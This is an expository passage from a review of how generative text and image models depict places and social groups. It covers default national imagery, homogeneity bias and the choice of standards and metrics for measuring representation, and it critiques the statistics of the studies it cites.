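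| Farthest capitals | Frankfort 2,968, Saint Paul 2,731, Dover 2,531 | Dover 3,840, Olympia 3,431, Bismarck 3,193 |

Beneduce and colleagues conclude that both models can draw varied American places when a prompt names them, but produce a narrow range of big-city images when it says only "USA".

### Do the distances show a narrow default?

The regional groups are good evidence that the models can draw varied places. If a state's name didn't affect the pictures, Arizona would be no more likely to be grouped with Nevada than with any other state. The groups don't show that the pictures are accurate, because the study compared the pictures only with one another.

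The claim about "USA" is harder to establish, because even a perfect national mix would differ greatly from Hawaii. Streets could be scored from 0 for open country to 10 for a downtown. If a nation has three equally weighted places that average 0, 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect mix has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.2. A stereotype that copies the middle place has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1.

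| Fréchet distance to the place that averages | From a perfect mix | From a copy of the middle place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 35 | 25 |

In this example, the perfect mix is farther from every place than the stereotype is. A varied set is never close to its uniform parts, although Beneduce and colleagues expected an inclusive national prompt to be fairly close to a broad range of places. The best sign of a stereotype here is the distance of zero, because a narrow default will nearly match some place. New Jersey's distance of 332 may be such a near match. To know whether 332 is small, we would need the distance between two batches of pictures from the same prompt, which the study doesn't report.

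The researchers had the pictures to build the mixture but never did. Three from each state would make an equally weighted pool of 150, and they could have measured its distance from "USA" directly. They could also have compared how much the "USA" pictures vary with how much the pooled ones do. That comparison would be more reliable than the Fréchet distance, whose upward bias matters with only 150 pictures per place and 384 numbers per embedding. The bias probably doesn't explain the eightfold range, because New Jersey's entire estimate is only 332, and the bias can't be much larger than that for a state whose pictures vary about as much.

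The full rankings also fit poorly with the idea that "USA" means a metropolis. For FLUX, Mississippi (696) and Kansas (697) are much closer to "USA" than California (1,962) and Florida (1,989). Phoenix, the most populous state capital, ranks 39th of the 50 capitals for FLUX and 33rd for Stable Diffusion. FLUX's pictures of New Jersey and New York fell into the same group as those of Kansas and Oklahoma. Perhaps the "USA" pictures mainly lack a distinctive landscape, such as palm trees, desert or mountains. The examples printed in the paper show dense city streets, but nobody counted how many of the 150 "USA" pictures do. A person could settle the question by labelling them, which would take an hour.

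The word "street" in the prompt could also make the models more likely to draw a town when the place name leaves the setting open. It doesn't force them to, since the same "street-view" wording produced open roads in the mountain states. Beneduce and colleagues left out words about season, weather and style to isolate the effect of the place name. But because they used only one template, they can't separate what the models associate with "USA" from what they associate with "a street-view photo of USA". Repeating the study with "a road in", "a home in" and "a landscape in" would help.

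### Small places and misleading names

Some capitals are among the farthest from "USA" because the models drew the wrong place. FLUX gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, the capital of Washington state, buildings like those of ancient Greece. Beneduce and colleagues counted four of the five farthest capitals in each model as misdrawn. These distances are therefore little evidence of whether the national default leaves out small American cities.

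The names are the most likely cause. Dover is also an English port, Montpelier is one letter away from Montpellier in France, and Pierre is a French first name. The study lists the capitals without their states. A prompt for "Dover, Delaware" would show whether the model lacks knowledge of the town or only misinterpreted the name.

A study of four places in and around Virginia avoided this problem by having people who knew the area judge the pictures. Junghwan Kim and colleagues used DALL·E 2 to depict Blacksburg, Richmond, Virginia Beach and Washington, D.C., then had 129 participants rate how realistic the pictures looked and how well they captured each place's identity (Virginia Tech, 2026). The pictures covered five elements that the planner Kevin Lynch used to describe cities: landmarks, districts, paths, edges (such as waterfronts) and nodes (such as squares).

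According to ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI's Imagination*, the two ratings added up to a score from 2 to 10. Landmarks averaged 5.0 for Blacksburg and 7.07 for the three larger cities, while scores for the other four elements differed little. The pictures of Blacksburg lacked Hokie Stone, the local stone used in the university's buildings, and one seemed to include a lake that doesn't exist.

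People who had lived in Blacksburg for at least five years gave its pictures lower ratings than newer residents did. This weakens the comparison between places, because the researchers recruited participants largely through the university, and many of them probably knew Blacksburg better than Richmond. They could have noticed more mistakes in the Blacksburg pictures even if the pictures of all four places had equally many.

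In WHRO's *AI may have limitations when illustrating smaller, rural cities* (2026), Kim said the model did worse for rural, low-density and low-income areas. Comparing four places isn't enough to separate those causes, and a college town of about 45,000 people isn't a typical rural community. The study is better evidence about landmarks. A model can draw a plausible small-town street without information about the town, but it needs that information to show the right building materials.

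### When the default is the countryside

Ugandan raters complained of the opposite default. *Back to the Communities* tested Google's Gemini app with 13 prompt templates, generating three pictures per template for each of eight countries, or 312 pictures. The topics included breakfast, schools, birthdays and transport. One template requested a person in the country and another requested a person in a particular city, town or village, so that the researchers could compare the two. A researcher and two or three other people from each country judged that country's pictures. They rated coherence, realism and their own reactions on five-point scales, and marked whether each picture contained stereotypes or anything demeaning.

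The raters saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and marked half of those as demeaning. Ugandan raters marked 60% of theirs as demeaning, the highest share of any group. The researchers partly attributed this to pictures that showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One rater objected that a house in 2025 need not be a grass-thatched hut.

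Naming Uganda's capital failed to produce a city scene, which is a different failure from the one in the American study, where naming a state or city produced scenes that "USA" did not.

The evidence about Kampala is limited, however. If the Ugandan group used its city template only for Kampala, the finding is based on three pictures, too few to rule out that the model usually draws Kampala as a city. The three may not have been independent, because the researchers noticed that Gemini produced suspiciously similar pictures when given similar prompts close together, and suspected that the app was reusing earlier work. The Ugandan raters also agreed little better than chance about which pictures were demeaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09).

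A larger study found a similar contrast in the backgrounds of pictures. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used each of four open models to generate 250 pictures of each of ten objects in each of 16 countries, and had a vision-language model label them. Dirt or gravel roads appeared behind 77% of the Nigerian cars, and paved roads behind 85% of the American ones. The labeller matched the majority of human raters on 85% of background questions in a separate check, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But a dirt road can indicate poverty as well as countryside, and this result covers only one of the ten objects.

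Poverty also appears when the prompt asks for a city, so drawing more cities wouldn't fix the problem. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South wrote prompts about their own surroundings, including streets and children in cities, and the models often returned poor and dirty scenes. One prompt described a boy studying physics at a high school in the Indian state of Jharkhand, and the picture still showed poverty.

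Not all models depict America as modern and Africa as traditional, either. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) scored pictures from five models on a scale from traditional to modern. Pictures for the United States, and for prompts that named no country, leaned modern in all five models. Pictures for Kenya leaned traditional in only one, and the results for Nigeria and India were mixed or too weak to distinguish from chance.

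People don't always object to a rural default. The Swiss raters in the Gemini study found stereotypes in every picture of their country but marked none as demeaning, explaining that Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists. People from one country can also disagree about which part of it a picture shows. Two French-speaking Swiss raters gave a picture of "a person in Switzerland" 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German-speaking rater gave it 1. The German-speaking rater had noticed that some of the group's pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss.

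In a product that rewrites prompts, countryside scenes in the output may come from the rewriter. Urman and colleagues found "meadow", "valley" and "lake" among the words most distinctive of rewritten prompts about Switzerland, and "forest" among those for Sweden.

We know little about how the newest image models split their pictures of a country between city and countryside. The American, Virginian and Ugandan results all come from models released between 2022 and 2025. Liu and colleagues' Vienna pictures include some from GPT Image 1.5, but they don't cover a whole country.

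### A design for one nation

An evaluator could combine both comparisons in a study of homes in India. Homes are a better subject than streets because they are as typical of villages as of cities. The study needs four prompts, each reworded in the same ten ways, with 20 pictures per wording. People from Indian cities and villages then label the setting of each picture and say whether the home looks poor. The results might look like this invented example.

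| Prompt | Urban setting | Looks poor |
|---|---|---|
| "a home" | 60% | 5% |
| "a home in India" | 32% | 85% |
| "a home in a city in India" | 95% | 20% |
| "a home in a village in India" | 5% | 70% |

The share of urban settings reveals the weight that the national prompt gives to cities:

*w* = (national share − village share) / (city share − village share) = (0.32 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.30.

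With 200 pictures per prompt, the margin of error is at least about 8 points either way. The model passes if city and countryside are weighted by population, since roughly a third of Indians live in cities. It would fail if they were weighted by land area, since cities cover only a small part of the country.

Poverty gives a different result. With a weight of 0.30 on cities, the mix predicts poor-looking homes in 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 70% = 55% of national pictures. The observed share is 85%, which no weights can produce because it is higher than the share for either cities or villages. The 15-point gap between the national and village prompts is also well above its 8-point margin of error. In this example, the words "in India" produce poor-looking homes more often when the prompt doesn't also specify a setting. An evaluator who tested only city and village prompts would have missed this.

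Other results would have other meanings:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The national pictures match the city pictures | The model treats the nation as urban by default |
| The national pictures match the village pictures | The model treats the nation as rural by default |
| The national shares fit one set of weights on every trait | The national prompt behaves like a mix, and the weights show which places it favours |
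| A national share lies outside the range of its parts | The nation's name adds something that neither setting explains |
| The city and village pictures look the same | The model ignores the setting, as Gemini may have done for Kampala |
| The unspecified pictures match those of one nation and not those of others | The model's default home is in that nation |

The last row requires national prompts for several countries. An evaluator who compares India with France should also include French cities and villages, to avoid mistaking a difference in setting for a difference in wealth.

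These prompts say "a city" and "a village" without naming one, so they test only the setting. A second round could test named places. The evaluator could draw 50 towns and villages at random from the census, with probability proportional to population, and include the state in every prompt. Pooling equal numbers of pictures from each place would then weight the results by population. Many of the villages will appear rarely or never in the model's training data. If their pictures look just like those for "a village in India", the model is producing a generic village, and residents would have to judge how much it resembles theirs.

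## Are some groups shown with less variety than others?

A model can depict two groups equally favourably and still show far less variety in how one of them lives. For example, it might draw an attractive Indian village but draw the same one every time. Researchers call this gap in variety *homogeneity bias*.

### Equal averages, unequal variety

Suppose a model writes ten stories about French farmers and ten about Indian farmers. A reader notes each plot and rates each farmer from 1 (contemptible) to 5 (admirable).

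| Plot | Rating | French farmers | Indian farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the crop in a drought | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Falls in love | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wins a prize | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Quarrels with a neighbour | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Designs a machine | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Both groups average 4.0, so comparing averages shows no difference. The effective number of plots at order 2 is 5 for the stories about French farmers and 1.2 for those about Indian farmers. None of the stories about Indian farmers is insulting, but someone who read all ten would get the impression that Indian farmers do little except survive droughts.

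The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4's stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu, and that its descriptions of Latina women often used the words "passionate", "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) counts uniform output as a failure wherever the aim is fair representation, because such output can involve both erasure and stereotyping.

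People have a similar bias. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) cites psychological studies in which people saw members of low-status groups as more alike than members of high-status groups. It also cites studies that found that seeing a group as more varied reduces prejudice and discrimination.

### The early studies

In 2023 the news outlet Rest of World generated 3,000 pictures with Midjourney for *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*. It made 100 pictures for each combination of five subjects (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food) and six countries (China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States). Most of the people in the "person" pictures appeared to be men for every country except the United States, where 94 of the 100 were women. That gives the American pictures an effective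 number of at most 1.13 genders. A claim about variety therefore has to name the trait, because even a dominant country can be shown with very little variety on one trait.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai measured variety in text. They had GPT-3.5 write about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, with 500 texts for each prompt. They requested 30 words per text because texts of different lengths are hard to compare. They then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

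Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. A random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. The gap between women and men was only 0.037 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from texts about Hispanic Americans, and texts about White men and White women didn't differ in similarity. Six other ways of computing the embeddings used to measure similarity gave the same overall results for ethnicity and gender.

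By this score, the two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice", and in both the hero overcame stereotypes and inspired other people to do the same.

The result is less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis used 12,974,000 similarities from only 52,000 texts. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so one unusual story changes 499 scores. Lee and colleagues also assumed that the gap between groups was the same in all 13 formats. A safer test would compute the gap separately for each format and treat the results as 13 observations. If the gap had the same direction in all 13, the p-value would be 2/2¹³, or about 0.0002, which is still strong evidence.

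### Do newer models do the same?

Later results are mixed. Five follow-up experiments in 2024 measured the bias directly from a model's outputs, without embeddings. The bias varied greatly with small, arbitrary changes to the situation or the wording. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the embedding models rather than GPT-3.5.

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, again used embeddings, but with 200 prompt templates. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, wrote 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. In five of the models, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people, while Chocolatine, a small open model, showed the reverse. Stories about women were also more alike than stories about men in five models, with the reverse in a version of Microsoft's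 Phi-4.

The five-out-of-six result is fairly weak evidence. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, at least five would lean in the expected direction 11% of the time, and three of the models come from OpenAI, so their results may not be independent. The p-values within each model are very small, but they again treat pairs of texts as separate observations. In all three OpenAI models, stories about White men varied most, followed by those about Black men, White women and Black women. Gender therefore mattered more than it had in GPT-3.5, where it hardly mattered.

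Lee and Jeon also tested whether texts about some groups are more alike because the model is more certain of its next word when writing about those groups. They measured the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each position and found no gender difference in any model and a consistent difference for race in only two. They conclude that this kind of certainty doesn't explain the bias. That would explain an earlier finding that changing the temperature doesn't remove it.

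The result also leaves room for doubt about the embeddings, which could be exaggerating how alike the stories about some groups are. The average entropies at each position add up to the entropy of the whole text, so stories of equal length about the different groups must vary about equally as strings of words. The stories about some groups could still vary less in meaning, because different strings, such as "a brave nurse" and "a courageous nurse", can mean nearly the same thing.

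### Traditional dress in the kitchen and on the football pitch

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) covered far more countries. DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview each generated pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Alsudais labelled all 2,060 pictures by hand.

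Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the pictures. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Across activities, it ranged from 12% for laptop work to 45% for cooking. In the two sports, 15.9% of the pictures showed people in clothes impractical for the activity.

To test whether dress depends on region, Alsudais used the *chi-square* statistic,

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected,

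where the expected counts are those that would occur if region made no difference. The Middle East and North Africa had 210 pictures, so about 60 should show traditional dress, and about 148 did. That cell alone adds about 130, and the total over all cells is 386.1. Because χ² grows with the number of pictures, Alsudais also reports *Cramér's V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With only two kinds of dress it is √(χ²/*n*), or √(386.1/2,060) = 0.43, a moderate to strong association. The association with national income was weaker, at 0.28.

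The test assumes that the pictures are independent, but there were ten per country. In the worst case, all ten would agree, leaving only 206 independent observations and a χ² of about 39. That is still well above the 22.5 needed for a p-value of 0.001, so the association with region would still hold.

A higher share of traditional dress doesn't establish that a region's pictures vary less. With only two categories, a region with 70% traditional dress has an effective number of 1.7 categories, while one with 10% has 1.2 and counts as less varied. The category "not traditional" also combines suits, aprons and football shirts. And with one picture per country, activity and model, the study can't measure how much pictures from the same prompt vary. Alsudais did repeat some prompts that had produced impractical traditional dress, and for one country's soccer players, nine of ten new pictures showed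 it again.

Prompt rewriting probably contributed to this pattern. DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the pictures that showed traditional dress and 16.6% of the others, though in a cooking scene the word could also describe the food. One rewrite asked for players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the picture showed traditional clothes unsuited to soccer. Gemini's interface didn't supply rewritten prompts, so it is unknown whether rewriting contributed to the pattern in its pictures.

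### Does a new activity change the picture?

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied *exoticism*, the exaggeration of a few features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. They tested whether a stereotype persists when the prompt adds an activity that should change the scene. They generated 25 pictures with Stable Diffusion for each prompt of the form "Person from Libya getting groceries" and used CLIP embeddings to compare them with pictures for "Person from Libya".

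| Country in the prompt | Average similarity to pictures with no activity |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom and Australia | 0.42 each |
| Colombia (lowest of the other 13) | 0.63 |
| India | 0.70 |
| Papua New Guinea (highest) | 0.88 |

The three Western countries averaged 0.40, and the other 13 averaged 0.74. The generated Americans wore polo shirts for golf and aprons for cooking, while the Mexicans wore sombreros for both and the Egyptians cooked in pharaohs' striped headcloths.

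The high scores are more informative than the low ones. Two sets of pictures can have a high average similarity to each other only if each set is uniform. With a score of 0.88, the baseline pictures of Papua New Guineans must have an average similarity to one another of at least 0.88², or 0.77. A low score could mean either that American pictures change with the activity or that they vary so much that even two batches from the same prompt would score 0.40. Ghosh and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and the activity-appropriate clothes support it. They could have confirmed it by comparing the baseline American pictures with one another.

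The choice of countries also makes the contrast larger than a random sample would. The researchers chose the 13 countries using earlier reports of bias, and the three Western ones because image models were known to handle them well. Japan, France and Brazil might fall anywhere between the two groups.

A comparison within the United States avoids some of these problems. Prompts for Americans wearing caps produced pictures of baseball caps, while prompts for Indigenous Americans wearing caps still produced people in feathered headgear. In the pictures of parliament, Americans sat in chairs and Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire.

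### Which disability does "disability" mean?

*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" with 100 pictures for each of three specific prompts.

| Specific prompt | Similarity, Stable Diffusion XL | Similarity, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "a person with mobility impairment" | 0.90 | 0.84 |
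| "a blind person" | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| "a deaf person" | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both models' general pictures were closest to mobility impairment, more clearly so for Stable Diffusion XL.

Each average covers 10,000 pairs, since each of 100 pictures meets each of 100 others. But a general picture with unusual lighting affects 100 pairs at once, so these aren't 10,000 independent observations. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variance due to the general and the specific pictures, and σ₃² the variance left over. The average then has a variance of

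σ₁²/100 + σ₂²/100 + σ₃²/10,000.

The scores for mobility impairment in Stable Diffusion XL have a standard deviation of 0.030. If the 10,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.0003. If the general and specific pictures each account for a quarter of the variance, it is 0.0021, about seven times as large. The gap of 0.09 between mobility impairment and blindness is far larger than either standard error. Tian and colleagues also avoided treating the pairs as independent in their significance tests by using one score for each general picture.

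The prompt wording is a more serious concern. "A person with a disability" and "a person with mobility impairment" share a structure that "a blind person" lacks, which alone could make their pictures more alike. "A person with a visual impairment" would be a fairer comparison. CLIP also responds to backgrounds and colours, so it would help to count the wheelchairs in the pictures from the general prompt.

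The same study found that mood varied less for some groups than for others. A program classified the overall mood as negative in 99.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. For blindness, deafness and mobility impairment, it classified 34.3% as negative and 65.7% as positive. The effective number of moods is therefore 1.01 for mental disorders and 1.8 for the other group. The prompts explain part of this difference, because depression and anxiety are emotional states. The program's classifications are also unreliable. It rated DALL·E 3's pictures of mental disorders as less negative than Stable Diffusion XL's, but three people who compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, chose DALL·E 3's as more negative 66 times out of 93.

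### Cars for women and laptops for men

Naming a group in a prompt can make pictures less varied, even when they contain no people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines pictures of eight kinds of object, from cars to teddy bears, generated by five image models. For each object, one prompt named only the object, and nine others also named the people it was for, as in "car for women, one product only, no people". Each model generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. GPT-4o labelled eight traits of each picture, such as colour and body type, and a human check agreed with 92.3% of 1,040 labels.

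Cars generated for men were mostly sedans, and those for women were compacts or hatchbacks. Flux 2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold. GPT Image 1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown, and it sometimes printed the group's name on the object. Imagen 4 and Flux produced menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". Images from prompts that named no group were most similar to those for middle-aged and White people, and least similar to those for elderly people and women.

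Choi and colleagues report 852 cases in which all 20 pictures in a set had the same value for a trait. That is 26.6% of 3,200 (400 sets times eight traits), not 26.6% of all combinations of model, object and group, as they describe it. An average set was therefore uniform in about two of the eight traits. Two of the traits record whether there is text on the object or in the background, and 20 toasters without text are uniform but not stereotyped. The total also appears to include prompts that named no group. Even so, 20 rose gold laptops in a row are good evidence of a strong default, since we can then be 95% confident that the model makes at least 86% of laptops rose gold for that prompt.

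The audit shows clearly that naming a group in the prompt changes the object drawn, but its main results give uniformity by model and object and don't compare variety between groups. Some of the apparent variety came from errors. Stable Diffusion XL, which had the second-lowest uniformity score, broke the instructions in 56.4% of its pictures, for example by drawing several products.

The researchers then added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to some of the prompts with the largest gaps. Differences between groups fell by 30.9% on average. Flux's pictures became more varied within each group, but those of GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image became more alike. GPT Image 1 had made clearly different cars for men and for women, and now made nearly the same car for both. An evaluator who measured only the gap between groups would count that as a success. The average change in variety across the three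 models wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that such instructions usually make outputs less varied. Google's newer Nano Banana 2 also made laptops for women rose gold when the researchers ran the audit on it.

### What else could make a group look uniform?

Low measured variety can have at least four causes, and an evaluator can test for each, so it doesn't prove that a model's representation of a group is narrow.

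| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The group's name | Change only the name in a fixed template | Variety differs between names of similar length and detail |
| A longer prompt | Add an unrelated detail, such as "left-handed" | Variety falls as much as it does with the group's name |
| Tuning that narrows all outputs | Run the same prompts before and after tuning | Every group loses the same proportion of its variety |
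| The embedding | Change the group's name in finished texts | Similarity rises although nothing else has changed |

Prompt length matters most when only one of the two prompts names a specific group. "Indigenous American person" contains a detail that "American person" doesn't, and any added detail may reduce the variety of the outputs. Comparing prompts that each name a country, such as Libya and the United States, mostly avoids this problem. An evaluator can also replace an explicit group label with a personal name. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports that names associated with Black men and women tended to produce more realistic portrayals than the labels did. If using names also increases variety, the explicit label was probably causing some of the narrowing. Names can also suggest age and class, so an evaluator needs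 several for each group.

Models also give similar outputs when no group is involved. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* describes *mode collapse*, in which a model concentrates on the most common patterns in its training data and weakens or drops the rest. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 language models on 150 open-ended prompts made by rewording 30 questions. The models answered each prompt 20 times. The average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same prompt and 0.78 between answers to different paraphrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that answers to one prompt will always be somewhat alike. Two metaphors for time, one about a river and one about a thief, express different ideas but have the same language, topic, length and tone. These shared features account for much of a baseline similarity of about 0.7.

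If tuning reduces the variety of a model's outputs in general, that can't explain a gap between groups unless it affects some groups more than others. Suppose that before tuning, the effective number of plots in a model's stories is 12 for French farmers and 10 for Indian farmers. If the numbers after tuning are 6 and 5, both have halved and the relative gap is unchanged. If they are 6 and 2, tuning has reduced variety much more in the stories about Indian farmers. Outsiders can make this comparison only when a developer releases both the untuned and tuned versions of the model.

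The embedding is the hardest cause to rule out. An embedding trained mostly on Western pictures might separate a suit from a tracksuit but place two very different saris close together. In Alsudais's study, CLIP and two other scoring models generally rated pictures with traditional dress as better matches when the prompt named a country, although no prompt asked for traditional dress. Two of the three no longer did so when the country's name was left out. An embedding that ties clothing this closely to nationality may exaggerate how alike two people in traditional dress are.

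For text, the evaluator can take finished stories about White men, change only the words that name the group, and measure their similarity again. Any increase comes from the embedding, because the plots are the same. For pictures, people from each country can assemble a set of real photographs, with the same number of clearly different outfits in every set. If the embedding gives the Indian set a higher similarity score than the French one, it will do the same for generated pictures. The evaluator can also check variety without embeddings by having people label the plot, job or clothing.

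In the GPT-3.5 study, the prompts named every group in the same way and fixed the length of the texts, so prompt length is an unlikely explanation. The study's seven ways of computing embeddings agreed, but they all used related language models and could share a weakness. Relabelling the 52,000 texts would test for that without generating new ones.

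## What should the spread be compared with?

Suppose 70 of 100 pictures of an occupation show men. That is 20 percentage points more than an even split, but only 8 points more than the share of men in the job if 62% of its workers are men. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the share in the pictures alone whether the model did well or badly.

The standard also determines how many pictures the evaluator needs. If 70 out of 100 pictures show men, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 78%. That is enough to show that the model departs from an even split, but not that it departs from the workforce, because the workforce figure of 62% falls inside the interval. Showing that would take about 140 pictures with the same share of men.

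### Five candidate standards

*Equal shares* need no outside data and can't carry over past discrimination. The best argument for them is that the prompt "a doctor" gives no reason to favour any group, so the model shouldn't favour one either. But the targets depend on how the evaluator divides people into groups. With four racial categories, each should get 25%, and splitting one of them in two lowers every target to 20%. An even split also makes no sense for many traits. For example, it would require half of the Iranians a model depicts to wear turbans.

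The spread can be compared with *population statistics*, which can be checked. A model that shows a smaller share of women among doctors than there is in reality gives a false impression of the profession. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points of American workforce figures. The main objection is that a workforce reflects past discrimination, and a model that matches it helps keep the effects of that discrimination looking normal.

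The evaluator also has to choose a baseline population. Wei and colleagues compared eight image models with the world's population, which they count as about 11% White, but a developer whose users all live in Norway might reasonably choose a different one. Three of the models generated White faces more than 80% of the time. One of the three, Kolors, was also one of only two models with a roughly balanced gender mix, so a model can meet a standard on one trait and badly miss it on another.

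Mucher and colleagues compared the output of three image models with demographic data, using 50 variants each of prompts based on places, occupations and surnames. They describe their method as free of implicit normative definitions of fairness. That is true of the measurement, because a gap between a model's images and the census is a fact about the model. But calling the gap a fault also requires the premise that images ought to match the census, which statistics cannot establish.

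*Real photographs or human writing* can serve as the standard where no census exists. No census measures attractiveness, so *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs trained on attractiveness ratings from different populations. But people choose which photographs to take and which stories to tell, so a model could match a collection of photographs and reproduce all its omissions.

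*A target the user declares* fits the purpose of the pictures better than any general rule. For example, someone illustrating a leaflet for a clinic in Lagos knows who its patients are. However, a user can declare a stereotype as the target, and meeting that target shows only that the model follows instructions.

*Another group's outputs from the same model* also require no outside data, and comparing with them cancels out tendencies that affect all of the model's pictures. But the model may depict both groups wrongly, and real groups differ. Equal numbers of tractors in pictures of French and Indian farms would pass this test even if French farms were far more mechanised. The test works best for things that shouldn't depend on the group. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* gives one example, performance parity, which requires pictures of every group to be equally good and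 equally faithful to the prompt.

### OASIS and the missing statistics

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, argue that automatic tests often confuse bias with stereotyping. A model that draws mostly women doctors is biased, but the stereotype is that doctors are men. Their toolbox, OASIS, therefore counts only an excess of the stereotyped trait over its real-world share:

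stereotype score = max(0, generated share − real share).

In the opening example, "man" scores 8 points against the workforce. If only 40% of the pictures showed men, it would score zero.

The researchers generated 2,000 pictures for each nationality with each of three open models. They used ChatGPT to list possible stereotypes and CLIP to check whether the pictures showed them.

| Trait | Real share used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
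|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, wearing a turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69% | 38.2% |
| Iranian, with a beard | 34% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 83.5% |
| Indian, a man | 51% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 31.6% |
| Mexican, wearing a sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

The turban result is convincing because the gaps of 27 to 69 points are far larger than CLIP's error rate of about 4% on hats in a separate test.

The sombrero result depends on an assumed real share of 50%, not a statistic. Where figures were hard to find, Dehdashtian and colleagues treated the trait as a personal choice and assigned it a 50% chance. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore scores zero, although it put sombreros on more than a sixth of the Mexicans it generated. If the real share were 1%, the three models would score 56, 17 and 58 instead of 7, 0 and 9. In the paper's main table, 6 of the 15 traits concern clothing or ornament and have a listed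 real share of 50%. Dehdashtian and colleagues reject an even split as a standard for turbans, and the same objection applies to sombreros. It would be safer to ask people from the country for a plausible range and report the score at both ends.

Counting only overrepresentation also hides shortages. Only 31.6% of the Indians FLUX.1 drew were men, which scores zero, the same score a model would get if it never drew an Indian man. Adding "woman" to the list of traits would expose the gap, since women made up 68.4% of the Indians drawn, 19 points above their real share.

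Turning negative gaps into zeros also means that chance can only raise the average score. A model that exactly matches a real share of 50% would score 4.4 points on average with 20 pictures and 0.4 with 2,000.

OASIS pairs this score with a measure of how much the pictures vary along the trait, because a model could match the real shares by alternating between one male doctor and one female doctor. Stable Diffusion 3 had low stereotype scores on some traits, but its pictures tended to vary less.

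### The worst gap across many groups

An evaluator who checks gender, age and race separately gets three answers and may still miss a problem with older Black women. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted a measure from search systems that looks for the largest gap over many groups at once:

MPR = max over *c* in *C* of |average of *c* over generated pictures − average of *c* over reference pictures|.

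Each *c* is a function that assigns a number to every picture, such as +1 for a man and −1 for anyone else. *C* is the set of functions the evaluator allows. If 70% of the generated pictures show men, their average is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. An even split averages 0, so the gap is 0.40. A workforce that is 62% male averages 0.24, so the gap is 0.16. Both gaps are twice the difference in the share of men.

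The evaluator can give *C* one function per trait or include functions that combine traits. A decision tree of depth 2 can combine two yes-or-no traits and give +1 to a group such as women over 60. For trees of a given depth, MPR equals twice the total variation distance on whichever traits show the largest difference.

### What the sampling bounds mean

With *k* generated pictures and *m* reference pictures, Jung and colleagues bound the error in the estimated MPR. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, they state, it is no more than

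2*R*(generated) + 2*R*(reference) + *B*√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2(*k* + *m*))).

*B* is the largest difference between two values of the same function, which is 2 in the example above. *R* is the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the functions in *C* can fit labels assigned to the pictures at random. A larger set of functions fits random labels better, so it is more likely to produce a gap that is only noise.

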